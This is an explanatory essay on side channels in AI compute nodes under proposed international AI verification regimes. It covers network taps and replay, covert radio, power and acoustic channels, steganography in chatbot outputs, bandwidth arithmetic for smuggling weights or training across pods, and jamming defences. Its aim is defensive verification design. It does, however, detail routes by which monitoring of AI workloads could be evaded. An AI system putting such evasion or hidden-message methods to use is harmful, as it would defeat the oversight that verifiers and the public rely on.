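# Side channels on AI compute nodes: how hidden workloads could communicate, and how a verifier could stop them

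## What is a side channel on an AI compute node, and why would a verifier care?

A side channel on an AI compute node is any path by which information enters or leaves the machine other than the intended content of its monitored network links. A compute node is one server holding several accelerators, the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that train and run AI models. The path can be radio, light, sound, cooling water, the current in a power cable, or the timing of otherwise ordinary network traffic. Spies and security engineers have worked with side channels for decades. Under a more recent proposal for checking international agreements on AI, inspectors would record everything that passes over the chips' network cables. AI policy researchers began studying side channels because that record would miss information sent by any other route.

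Suppose two governments have agreed that neither will run an AI model it has not declared. In one country, a data centre has a group of 576 GPUs that serves a declared chatbot to ordinary customers, and inspectors from the other country have put a recording device on the cable that connects this group to the outside world. The operators then load a second, undeclared model and use it to write material for a covert influence campaign. The second model fits easily, because a modern rack of AI servers has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest current models, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of defences from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) Technical Governance Team. But someone has to give the hidden model its instructions and collect what it writes. The inspectors' device would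 record any of this sent over the cable, so the operators need another route, such as a small transmitter hidden inside a server and a receiver on the other side of the wall.

### The machines and their cables

Accelerators sit in nodes, nodes sit in racks, and a group of racks wired as one unit is a pod (Nvidia calls it a "scalable unit"). A data centre may hold many pods. The pod in the case above has eight racks of 72 GPUs each, as in MIRI's example design.

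These machines have two kinds of network link. Frontend links connect a pod to the outside world through the rest of the data centre, and carry customers' requests, the model's replies, file transfers and administrators' sessions. Backend links connect servers to one another and to storage, and carry mostly tensors, large blocks of numbers that are hard to interpret without knowing the computation they belong to.

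Far less data crosses a pod's frontend link than passes between servers. MIRI estimates that a pod could serve customers at thousands of tokens (word fragments) per second per GPU and still need less than ten gigabits per second on its frontend link. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect about 100 gigabytes per second at each recording point between servers, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Recording at the pod's outer edge is therefore much cheaper, at least for pods that only answer customers.

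Inspectors choose where to draw that edge, and their choice determines what counts as a side channel. Chips inside the edge may exchange data freely and unmonitored. Operators often split the work of answering a request between two pods, one to process the prompt and one to generate the reply, with heavy traffic between them. The edge then naturally goes around the pair, unless the operator reconfigures the pods so that each does both jobs. A large training run may need an edge around the whole cluster. Tighter edges leave less room for chips to cooperate unobserved, but there are more of them to build and watch.

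### Prover, verifier and tap

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover owns the data centre and must show that it follows the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims. A prover can be a company or a state, and a verifier can be a government body or a third party such as an international agency. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make each state both a prover and a verifier. The prover reports what its chips do, and an undeclared workload is any computation on monitored chips that it leaves out of the report.

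The RAND paper divides the verifier's job into four subgoals. The verifier must confirm that the prover really ran the computations it declared (1.A), that those computations obey the rules (1.B), that declared clusters of chips have no large undeclared uses (2.A), and that there are no hidden clusters (2.B). The second model on the pod is the kind of violation 2.A is meant to catch. Because a rational prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely, the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, so the verifier must check carefully for undeclared uses.

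The paper is about amounts of computing that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. If the bottom of that range is 2,000 chips for three months, a single pod of 576 chips would need about ten months of full-time cheating to reach it. So the same trick repeated across many pods is more worrying.

A network tap, the recording device in the example, copies or fingerprints all data passing over a cable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, who also wrote the MIRI survey, describes step by step how taps could expose a hidden workload. A customer's request and the reply both pass through the tap, which does not interpret them. For each batch of traffic, the tap computes a hash (a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the data change at all) and sends the hash to both parties. The prover keeps the data,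 along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover feeds the data into a small sealed set of computers on the prover's site, in which each side has machines it trusts. Those machines check that the data match the hash. They then rerun the declared model on the declared request and compare the result with the recorded reply, a procedure called replay. A prover that cannot produce matching data fails outright. If the data match but the replay gives a different answer, the cause might be a technical fault or a false declaration, and an investigation follows.

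If the operators of the hidden model send its output over the cable, they have to pass it off as the work of a declared computation, and replay tests whether it is. This all depends on Cankaya's premise that the prover can communicate with the pod only across the tapped link. That condition is called an air gap, which here means no connection apart from the monitored ones, rather than the usual meaning of no connection at all.

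Baker and colleagues include the same condition in their sketch of a tap protocol. They write that logging what goes in and out of the accelerators requires "verifying limits on significant data exchanges via side-channels", and suggest that inspections, cameras, physical barriers and sensors may help. "Limits" implies that some leakage is acceptable. Taps are one of six layers of verification in their scheme, and the others are features built into the chips, power meters and similar devices, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If the air gap leaked too much, the evidence from the taps would be unreliable and the verifier would have to depend on the other layers.

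Methods that never read the traffic can have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a deliberately slow link to the outside. The outside link can carry the tokens of a chatbot's replies but not gradients, the bulky corrections that chips must exchange to train a model together. The protection depends entirely on the low bandwidth to the outside, and a fast enough side channel would add bandwidth without anyone's knowledge.

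An air gap is hard to prove because it is a negative claim. Harack and colleagues note that a prover would have to convince the verifier that the main cables are adequately monitored, that no other hardware in the building could send a signal out, and that nobody could bring in new hardware unnoticed. Shrinking electronics make the last two harder to show, and Harack and colleagues mention small drones as one way a device might get inside.

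### Side channels, covert channels and steganography

Writers on security use these terms loosely, and the differences affect what a verifier can do.

Side channel is the broad term, and it includes leaks that nobody intends. In 1985, for example, the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that an eavesdropper in a van outside a building could pick up a computer monitor's stray radio emissions and rebuild the picture on its screen.

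A covert channel is a side channel that someone uses on purpose to send a message. One example in the MIRI survey is an experiment in which Guri and colleagues sent data out along a computer's power line by varying the processor's power consumption. They used only software, and an inspector would have found nothing unusual about the hardware.

Steganography hides a message inside permitted content. For example, the declared chatbot could answer a question about gardening while its choices among equally good wordings encode a second message for a reader who knows the code. The message passes through the tap as part of the recorded answer, and a metal wall cannot stop it. Replay might help, provided that the declared model must produce exactly the recorded words when given the declared request. Cankaya warns that outputs the verifier cannot reproduce exactly could still carry hidden information.

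A hidden workload could send a message by varying the time between data packets. The message would travel over the monitored cable, but a tap that records only the packets' contents would miss it.

### Two units

Engineers measure the capacity of any channel, including a side channel, in bits per second. A bit is a yes-or-no choice, and a plain English character usually takes eight of them. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which a channel of one kilobit (1,000 bits) per second would carry in 24 seconds. A gigabit per second is a million times faster. MIRI proposes tolerating hidden channels of a few kilobits per second, arguing that channels this slow are of little use to a cheater.

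The strength of a signal usually appears in decibels (dB), which express the ratio of two powers on a logarithmic scale:

dB = 10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

Ten decibels mean a factor of ten, twenty a factor of a hundred, and three a factor of about two. Negative values work the same way downwards, so a barrier that weakens a signal by 60 dB lets through one millionth of its power. The convenience is that successive losses add up: a 40 dB wall followed by a 20 dB filter gives 60 dB. Decibels also describe the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of a signal divided by the power of the noise around it. At −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal. (The related unit dBm gives an absolute power, measured against one milliwatt.)

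### The owner as the sender

In ordinary security, the owner of a machine wants to protect its secrets from eavesdroppers, so the owner can be relied on to install filters and keep the doors shut. A verifier cannot rely on the prover in this way, because the prover may itself be the sender. The prover bought the servers, controls their software, and may have planted hardware in them. MIRI assumes that a state would hide devices in places where the state expects even a trained inspector to find nothing.

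Van Eck's eavesdropper had to take whatever the monitor emitted, whereas a prover can choose a good transmitter and a good receiver and match them to each other. The speeds that academics reached with unmodified computers in published experiments are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what a determined state could do.

In another respect, the verifier's task is easier than guarding an encryption key, which is lost once a few hundred bits leak. The verifier only has to keep the hidden flow of data too small to support a useful hidden operation. Existing standards for shielded rooms and filters were developed to protect secrets such as keys, so they aim for near-zero leakage. Cankaya doubts that products built to these standards suit the verifier, partly because the power-line filters are made in small volumes and mostly by hand.

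The prover also has to worry that the verifier's equipment will leak its trade secrets, customer data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The taps in Cankaya's design therefore send out only hashes, and the prover receives a copy of every hash to check. The sealed computers that perform the replay need a far stricter air gap than the pods do, because they handle the prover's secrets on equipment that the verifier controls. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter there.

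Both of his papers treat the prover as a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. The term comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. The idea is to deter cheating by making the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, larger than the expected gain.

### A young field

Work on defences for this purpose has barely moved beyond the design stage. The main survey so far, which MIRI published on 29 May 2026, came out of a three-week research sprint. Cankaya asks readers to challenge his list of channels, and says the parties to an agreement would probably want to build and attack a prototype before trusting such a design. He also calls the threats section of his system overview under-developed. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts, but they circulated their paper before formal peer review, and their description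 of the tap protocol includes two sentences on side channels.

Research on attacks is much older and larger than research on defence. Researchers have built many of these channels and measured how fast they carry data. Individual defences, such as shielded enclosures and power filters, have also been tested. But the claim that a cheap combination of them would work across a whole data centre, against an owner who wants it to fail, still rests on calculation and one researcher's judgement.

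## How much hidden bandwidth would matter?

To prevent all leakage, a verifier would have to block every physical effect by which one machine can influence another, including slow heat drift and weak magnetic fields. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes trying to stop even single bits from getting out as "likely futile". MIRI would instead allow single-digit kilobits per second. That limit assumes a perfect transmitter and receiver, so real devices hidden in a rack would carry less.

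The main argument for the allowance is that it lowers costs. The verifier can ignore channels that are inherently slow, such as heat. Sheet metal, noise and inspections can handle the rest, replacing the elaborate enclosures that protect state secrets. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the hardware they guard. The proposal also relies on the prover's fear of detection and on information-theoretic limits to every channel's capacity, which hold however clever the attacker is.

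None of this shows that a few kilobits per second are harmless, a question MIRI addresses only briefly. It calculates that copying out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years at 5 kbit/s. It calls such rates useless for ordinary training across pods and "borderline useless" for hidden inference (running a trained model) spread over several machines. Anyone can check these claims by dividing the number of bits to send by the bits per second. The claims about copying weights and training hold up better than the one about inference, but even they hold only under certain conditions.

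### Copying a model out

MIRI's example model stores each of its 70 billion parameters in 8 bits. The arithmetic is:

70 × 10⁹ × 8 = 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits

5.6 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.5 years

At 1 kbit/s the same file takes almost 18 years. DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, would take 34 years to send even at 5 kbit/s, and its weights would be obsolete by then.

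A thief could use fewer than 8 bits per parameter, though. Engineers who compress models normally want them to run fast afterwards. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a thief who can tolerate slow unpacking and then retrain the damaged copy to restore its quality, which allows much smaller files. At 2 bits per parameter, a figure chosen only for illustration, stealing the 70-billion-parameter model would take under eleven months at 5 kbit/s and nearly four and a half years at 1 kbit/s, so the verifier's choice of limit matters even within the single-digit range.

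### Training one model across pods

To train one model on many pods, operators usually give each pod a copy of the model and a different share of the data. The pods average their gradients after every step. For 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is 1.12 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 35 years to send at 1 kbit/s. A full training run needs thousands of exchanges.

Researchers have been cutting this traffic so that they can train over ordinary internet connections. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites exchange only the net change. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a descendant of DiLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants contributing at a time. The participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps and sent only one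 value in 64, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. They kept track of what they left out so that they could include it in later updates. This compression shrank each exchange more than 146-fold, and the model was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre.

One of these compressed updates is still about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, which would take 184 days to send at 1 kbit/s. The run lasted more than 110,000 steps, so it needed more than 3,600 exchanges, which would take over 1,800 years at that rate. To keep up with the real run, in which participants computed for 20 minutes between exchanges, a pod would need a hidden channel of about 13 Mbit/s. These calculations use the published settings.

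A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It models a developer who hides a training run by spreading it over many small sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The run takes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of training compute), about half the estimate for GPT-4. The hardware would cost about $13 million if the sites had connections of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Even the slowest of these connections is 10,000 times faster than a 1 kbit/s leak. The dollar figures are rough, because Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but a 10,000-fold gap leaves room for error.

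Rahman thinks bandwidth caps are hopeless against undiscovered sites, because household broadband is fast enough and there are too many customers to audit. A cap makes more sense on a pod that the verifier already watches. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested one on two small servers with four GPUs in total. DiLoCo, with one exchange every 500 steps, cut the traffic between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the 1 megabyte per second limit they propose for declared links. A limit of 1 kilobit per second on side channels would be 8,000 times stricter than theirs.

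Splitting a single model between pods is no easier. *Agora* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers on different machines across the internet, and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) tests a related arrangement on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Both depend on heavily compressing the data passed between layers. Without compression, a model as wide as Covenant-72B passes 8,192 numbers from one layer to the next for every token. At 16 bits each, that is about 131,000 bits, which would take more than two minutes to send at 1 kbit/s. MIRI is therefore right about distributed inference when a single model is split between pods, but a cheater would seldom need to split a model that fits in one rack.

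The more serious way around the limit is to exchange updates far less often. Clymer suggests in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that models specialised in different subjects could train separately for weeks and then merge, with most of the benefit of ordinary training. Clymer adds that nobody knows how much learning in one subject depends on learning in another. A pod that sent one Covenant-sized update every six months would stay within 1 kbit/s. But merging after six months apart is very different from what Lidin and colleagues tested, so it would be rash to rely on it or to rule it out.

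### What one pod can train alone

A bandwidth limit has no effect on training that stays within one pod, and a modern pod is powerful. Rahman lists a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 162 petaFLOPS (1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations per second). A pod of eight such racks, running at 40% of its rated speed, would perform about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, so the pod could repeat that run in about 11 days. It would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers, in a little over seven months. A run as large as the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would take four years. The pod's speed and these training times are calculated from the cited figures.

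This is of limited use to a cheating prover for two reasons. The training data must already be on the pod, since 1.1 trillion tokens would take almost 600 years to arrive at 1 kbit/s. The finished model is also stuck there, for the same reason as any other model, so the prover could use it in place but not send it out through the leak.

Many research questions don't need a large model. Clymer points out that a developer could train thousands of small models in parallel, on separate racks, and send out only the results. A result might be a few numbers that show which of two training methods did better. If small experiments are a good way to improve AI software, the developer could make real progress under a kilobit limit.

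### Fine-tuning needs far less

The calculations for training across pods assume that the model starts from scratch. Once the pods hold a trained model, they can improve it with much smaller messages.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. Clymer describes a developer who generates attempts on the 95% of its chips that the verifier monitors and calculates the updates in a secret data centre with the other 5%. The developer must repeatedly send the updated model back to the monitored chips. At 1 kbit/s, each transfer would take 278 days for a small model of 3 gigabytes.

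But most of the update does not need to be sent. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weight changes in a typical reinforcement learning step are too small to register at the 16-bit precision at which the model runs. By sending only the changes that do register, they cut this traffic more than a hundredfold without losing anything. With a hundredfold reduction, each update to the 3-gigabyte model would take about 13 hours at 5 kbit/s, or nearly three days at 1 kbit/s. Clymer thinks updates a few hours apart would be good enough. An update that covered many steps would probably be larger and take longer to send, so this scheme looks marginal at 5 kbit/s and poor at 1 kbit/s.

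Some model updates are so small that limiting a channel to kilobits per second would not stop them. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. A 1 kbit/s channel carries 26 bytes in about a fifth of a second. The recipient must already have the original model and the fixed formula that converts the 13 numbers into changes to its weights. The tests covered only mathematics, and the model may have seen similar problems in its original training, so the result is weak evidence that such a small update could teach a model something new.

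*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, without using gradients. Its program scores 30 versions of a model, each with different random noise added to the weights, then shifts the weights towards the versions that scored well. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 31% to 67%.

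In Qiu and colleagues' method, a computer can recreate each draw of noise exactly from its seed, a short starting number, so pods that hold the same model could stay in step by sharing only seeds and scores. With 32 bits for each seed and each score, a round of 30 draws takes 1,920 bits, or about two seconds at 1 kbit/s. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Qiu and colleagues were not studying hidden channels and did not test the method over such a link. If it holds, pods could fine-tune a model together under a bandwidth limit that makes it impossible for them to train one from scratch.

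### Text gets out easily

Cankaya and colleagues give about 17 bits as the most that one token can carry, for a model with a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens. A channel of 1 kbit/s is open for 86,400 seconds a day:

1,000 × 86,400 ÷ 17 ≈ 5 million tokens per day

Ordinary text is predictable, so a cheater could send several times more of it by compressing it first. The hidden influence campaign from the opening example, with 50,000 posts a day of 100 tokens each, would fit easily. So would computer code, a military plan, or the answers to a few hundred hard questions with the reasoning included. MIRI's phrase "borderline useless" does not describe this kind of inference. Hidden models on separate pods could also work together if they exchanged text rather than the much larger sets of numbers that pass between a model's layers.

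A 1 kbit/s channel is too slow for a hidden service with large numbers of users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the output of current hardware at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, or 720,000 for a rack of 72. The channel carries 59 tokens per second, less than one ten-thousandth of the rack's output. A cheater would have to let the hidden model work at length inside the pod and send out only its conclusions. Many of the tasks that would worry another government can be done this way.

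### Many pods on one site

All these figures are for a single pod. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 174 pods of 576. If every pod leaks 1 kbit/s and someone can combine the streams, the site leaks 174 kbit/s. Pods that serve the same model hold the same weights, so each can send a different part of the file:

5.6 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 174,000 bits per second ≈ 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 37 days

If each pod can leak 5 kbit/s, the pods together could leak the 70-billion-parameter model in just over a week. MIRI's figure of three and a half years therefore holds only if 5 kbit/s is the limit for the whole site. The verifier could in theory divide that allowance among the pods, but each would get about 29 bits per second. A limit that low is so close to zero leakage that the savings that justified the allowance would disappear.

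Within a pod, too, a bandwidth limit is useful only if it applies to the sum of all the channels. MIRI counts 64 power cables in its eight-rack design, so a limit of 1 kbit/s on each would allow 64 kbit/s through the cables alone, not counting radio or sound.

Instead of tightening the limit on every pod, the verifier can add a second barrier around the building. The 174 streams then share one way out, and if the outer barrier holds their total to 5 kbit/s, exporting the weights takes three and a half years again, however much the pods leak into the hall. The verifier still needs the barriers around the pods, because without them the pods could exchange full gradients and train together as a single cluster. Pooling bandwidth helps a cheater much less with such training than with exporting weights, because every pod that holds a copy of the model has to receive the complete update through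 its own barrier.

A verifier should not expect the losses of the two barriers to add up, because a hidden relay in the hall could pick up faint signals from the pods and send them on at full strength. The relay could also pass them into the building's ordinary network, which is one reason to monitor the cables at the edge of the site as well. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway there that records and cleans all traffic entering or leaving the data centre. They calculate that, in the worst case, a fully loaded site of 200,000 GPUs could still send out 40 megabits per second of hidden data through the gateway in the wording of model outputs. The relay might also store what it receives. The 70-billion-parameter model is a 70-gigabyte file that fits on a memory stick, so the outer barrier has to include a check on what people carry out.

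Leaks also add up across sites. If the prover runs the model at ten sites and each leaks 5 kbit/s, the prover could extract the weights in about 130 days. An agreement that covers many sites would have to set each site's limit based on the total leak rate.

### What has to get in

A hidden workload also needs instructions, but these can be very short. A detailed prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 17 seconds to arrive at 1 kbit/s, and a command to start a job already on the disk needs only a few bits. Operators could also load a year's worth of tasks before the verifier switches on its equipment, and then no instructions would need to come in. Periodically wiping the pod's memory would make that harder.

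The monitored cable can also carry far more hidden data into the pod than any side channel. Customers can send a chatbot any text, and nothing stops the prover from posing as a customer and hiding a message in a request. The declared model answers the request normally and the replay gives the right result, while a hidden program on the same pod decodes the message. Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict this inbound path. They mention that a device could reword prompts while keeping their meaning, but worry that this would make the service worse.

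A prover could hide a large volume of data in the text entering a pod over the declared link. Clymer estimates that text flows into a rack at about 20 kilobytes per second in normal service, which comes to 160 kilobytes per second for eight racks. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model could enter a pod in about five days (arithmetic) in the extreme case where the prover wrote all the requests itself and every byte carried hidden data. A real cheater would manage much less, but even one hundredth of that rate would exceed a 5 kbit/s leak. Limiting side channels to kilobits per second therefore does little to keep hidden data out of a pod as long as the declared link accepts free text. The limit is mostly useful for outbound data, where replay can test what leaves over the cable.

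### What a kilobit limit rules out

A limit of a few kilobits per second, enforced for the site as well as for each pod, would stop a prover from using side channels to export a large model's weights in any useful time. It would also prevent the prover from training a large model from scratch across many pods with any method researchers have demonstrated, or from running a hidden service for the general public. The margin is wide for training but narrower for weight export, where compression and additional sites both reduce it.

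The limit would still allow any hidden work whose output is small compared with the computation behind it, including answers, code, plans, experimental results, small improvements to an existing model, and a model that one pod trains and then runs itself. A stricter limit would change little. At 1 bit per second, a thousand times less than the lower figure considered so far, a pod could still send out about 5,000 tokens a day, enough for a ten-page memorandum. Cankaya and colleagues accept this, and say the remaining risk is hidden computation combined with a faint signal that carries out its results. To catch that, the verifier has to account for what the chips computed as well as what data left the building.

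## How can a verifier cap a channel it cannot see?

Inspectors could miss a transmitter even after searching every server, so a verifier who claims that hidden channels carry at most a kilobit per second needs an argument that also covers transmitters nobody found. MIRI bases its argument on a result from information theory: the ratio of signal to noise sets a maximum data rate that no code or equipment can exceed. A verifier can therefore cap the data rate by controlling this ratio, even without knowing whether anyone is transmitting.

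### The Shannon–Hartley theorem

The maximum comes from a result named after the engineers Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second. B is its bandwidth, the width of the frequency range the signal can use, in hertz. A wider band lets the sender fit in more separate pulses each second. S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the noise power there in the same band. S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, written as an ordinary number rather than in decibels. It determines how many levels of signal strength the receiver can tell apart in one pulse, and the logarithm converts the number of levels into bits.

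A channel 1 megahertz (MHz) wide, with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of 4 megabits per second, since log₂(1 + 15) = 4. Doubling the signal's power raises the capacity to just under 5 megabits per second, so extra power adds little capacity once a signal is strong.

Power matters much more to a signal that is far weaker than the noise. For small ratios the logarithm is almost a straight line, and the formula becomes:

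C ≈ 1.44 × B × S/N

In this range, halving the signal or doubling the noise halves the capacity. The capacity never reaches zero, because a receiver can still recover each bit by averaging the signal over a long enough time.

The weak-signal formula also shows why the verifier's noise must cover the whole band a sender could use. If the noise is flat, with the same power N₀ in every hertz, then N = N₀ × B. The bandwidth cancels, so C ≈ 1.44 × S/N₀. A weak sender then gains nothing by changing frequency or spreading its signal over a wider band. If the noise is uneven, the sender can put all its power where the noise is weakest.

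### From the theorem to a limit

The verifier cannot measure S for a transmitter that it has not found, but it can reason about how large S could be. MIRI uses three quantities. P is the strongest signal that a transmitter could emit without inspectors or sensors noticing it. The attenuation factor, a, is the fraction of that power that gets through walls and filters to the hidden receiver. J is the power of the jamming, the noise that the verifier itself emits. The receiver gets at most P·a of signal and at least J of noise, so:

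C ≤ B × log₂(1 + P·a/J)

Suppose the verifier wants to hold a channel to 1% of its bandwidth, for example 1 kbit/s through a sound channel 100 kilohertz wide. The logarithm must then be no larger than 0.01:

P·a/J ≤ 2^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.007, or about −22 dB

The noise must be about 140 times as strong as the signal. Radio is harder, because the band is so much wider. To hold a band of 1 gigahertz (GHz, a thousand megahertz) to 1 kbit/s, the verifier has to keep the capacity to a millionth of the bandwidth:

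P·a/J ≤ 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007, or about −62 dB

Now the noise must be 1.4 million times as strong. A cap of 5 kbit/s instead of 1 kbit/s would lower the required noise by 7 dB, and a cap of 1 bit/s would raise it by 30 dB.

A small gap in the noise would invalidate the second result. Suppose the hidden receiver picks up one milliwatt of jamming, so that −62 dB corresponds to a signal of 0.7 billionths of a watt. If the jammer misses a slice 1 MHz wide, a thousandth of the band, the only noise there is the thermal noise present in any receiver at room temperature. By the same theorem, a sender that moved its signal into the gap could reach about 17 megabits per second.

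The jammer's position also matters, because J has to be the noise at the hidden receiver. MIRI's example design puts jammers inside the metal enclosure around a pod and aims them at individual racks. A receiver in the next rack gets the full noise and a signal weakened by the metal between the racks, so the formula applies unchanged. A receiver outside the enclosure gets both the signal and the noise through the same wall. If the wall weakens both by 40 dB, their ratio stays the same, and the wall helps only by bringing the signal closer to the natural noise outside. MIRI counts it as an advantage that the enclosure shields its surroundings from the jammer, but this also shields an outside receiver from the noise. The verifier could count the full effect of both the wall and the jamming only if it also made noise outside.

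### Attenuate, add noise, listen, remove

Metal walls and filters lower a, and jammers raise J. MIRI expects that a jammer could be orders of magnitude louder than servers' normal radio noise without harming the electronics.

The noise must also be hard to remove. *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring* (2020) describes how satellite navigation receivers defeat badly designed jammers. The receivers can filter out a narrowband jammer, ignore the moments when a pulsed jammer is on, and subtract a waveform they know in advance. A jammer that matches its noise to the spectrum of a known signal gains 4.3 dB over flat noise in that setting. The verifier can't do this matching because it doesn't know what spectrum a hidden transmitter would use, so it needs noise that is wideband, continuous and unpredictable.

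Sensors and searches both reduce P. A hidden transmitter has to keep its signal weak to avoid detection by the sensors, which MIRI suggests placing near the racks, where walls have not yet weakened the signal. In Cankaya's system overview, the sensors send the verifier only an alarm, which protects the prover's secrets. Inspectors remove the transmitters and unusual antennas they find. Whatever they miss is probably small and well disguised, which would tend to limit its power.

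A loud jammer would normally drown out the signals that a sensor beside it is trying to detect. Look-through jamming is the military term for jamming that lets the operator keep listening. MIRI distinguishes two versions, one that interrupts the noise to listen and one that subtracts the noise from the sensor's readings.

### Pausing the noise

In the interrupted version, the jammer and the sensor are close together. The jammer stops at a moment the prover cannot predict, and the sensor records until the jammer resumes. The hidden transmitter keeps sending until the silence reaches it, and the last of its signal then takes time to travel back to the sensor. Even a transmitter that reacts instantly is therefore exposed for one full round trip.

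Over 3 metres, radio waves take about 10 nanoseconds each way and sound takes about 9 milliseconds, nearly a million times longer. Ordinary electronics can easily stop a loudspeaker and record during the roughly 17 milliseconds that sound takes to make a round trip. For radio, the jammer must stop and the sensor must recover within 20 nanoseconds. A signal 1 GHz wide fits only a few dozen pulses into that time, too few to reveal a faint transmitter. Echoes of the jammer's signal from the metal walls would also fill part of that time.

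MIRI therefore considers pausing the jammer particularly effective against sound in air. The verifier could use longer pauses for radio, but a transmitter that monitors the jammer would then go quiet for most of each pause. Every pause also removes the noise that interferes with the hidden receiver, so pauses have to be short and rare.

### Subtracting the noise

In the continuous version, the jammer never stops. The jammer and the sensor use a shared secret seed to generate the same random-looking waveform, which the jammer broadcasts as noise. The path to the sensor delays and weakens the noise and adds echoes, and small differences between the two devices' clocks shift its frequency. The sensor estimates these changes, applies them to its own copy of the waveform, and subtracts the result from what it receives. This leaves any other signals, along with some noise that the estimate did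 not match. A hidden receiver without the seed cannot generate the copy it would need to subtract the noise.

Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues (2023), in *Known-Interference Cancellation in Cooperative Jamming*, tested the method with three off-the-shelf radios about half a metre apart on a table in an echo-free chamber. One radio broadcast noise 4 MHz wide, another sent a data signal of a kind common in smart-home devices, and the third received both. Subtraction reduced the noise by up to 39 dB, leaving about one part in 8,000. In one recording, the data signal was 28 dB below the noise before subtraction and 11 dB above the remaining noise afterwards. At high power, distortion and noise within the jamming signal limited the cancellation.

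Two related projects address practical obstacles. In *Wideband Cooperative Jamming with Band-Limited Known-Interference Cancellation*, Pärlin, Le Nir and colleagues (2024) reduced 12 MHz-wide noise by about 48 dB, with the radios connected by cables. Their method works even if the receiver picks up only a narrow slice of the noise, so a verifier might be able to divide a wide band among many simple receivers. In *High-Power Cooperative Jamming with Nonlinear Known-Interference Cancellation*, Pärlin, Turunen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to correct for the distortion that powerful amplifiers add.

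Subtraction is easier if one device does both the jamming and the listening, because there is then no clock difference between the two. A prototype in *Full Duplex Operation for Electronic Protection* (2020) suppresses its own transmission by 90 to 110 dB. In *Self-interference Cancelation Performance in Full-Duplex Jamming and Spectrum Monitoring*, Marin, Turunen and colleagues built a similar device to jam drones while watching the radio band. Its 80 MHz-wide noise completely hid two signals from other users, but both became clearly visible after subtraction. With some types of jamming, though, raising the power left more residue, which could hide weak signals.

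### What could the sensors miss?

The leftover noise gives a rough estimate of P. Suppose the sensor detects any signal as strong as the leftover noise, and is as well placed as the hidden receiver would be without the metal between the racks. If subtraction removes 39 dB, a transmitter must keep its signal at least 39 dB below the jamming to stay hidden. The metal must then weaken the signal by another 23 dB to reach −62 dB. If subtraction removes 48 dB, the metal only has to weaken it by 14 dB.

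On these assumptions, a louder jammer would not help. The leftover noise would grow with J and hide a proportionally stronger signal, so P would rise as fast as J. Once the leftover noise exceeds the sensor's own noise, the verifier can improve the limit only through better subtraction, thicker metal or longer averaging by the sensor.

The prover would try to violate the assumption about placement. It could point a directional antenna away from the sensor, or put the receiver a few centimetres from the transmitter. The servers' own radio emissions could also hide a weak signal and would probably make the subtraction less accurate.

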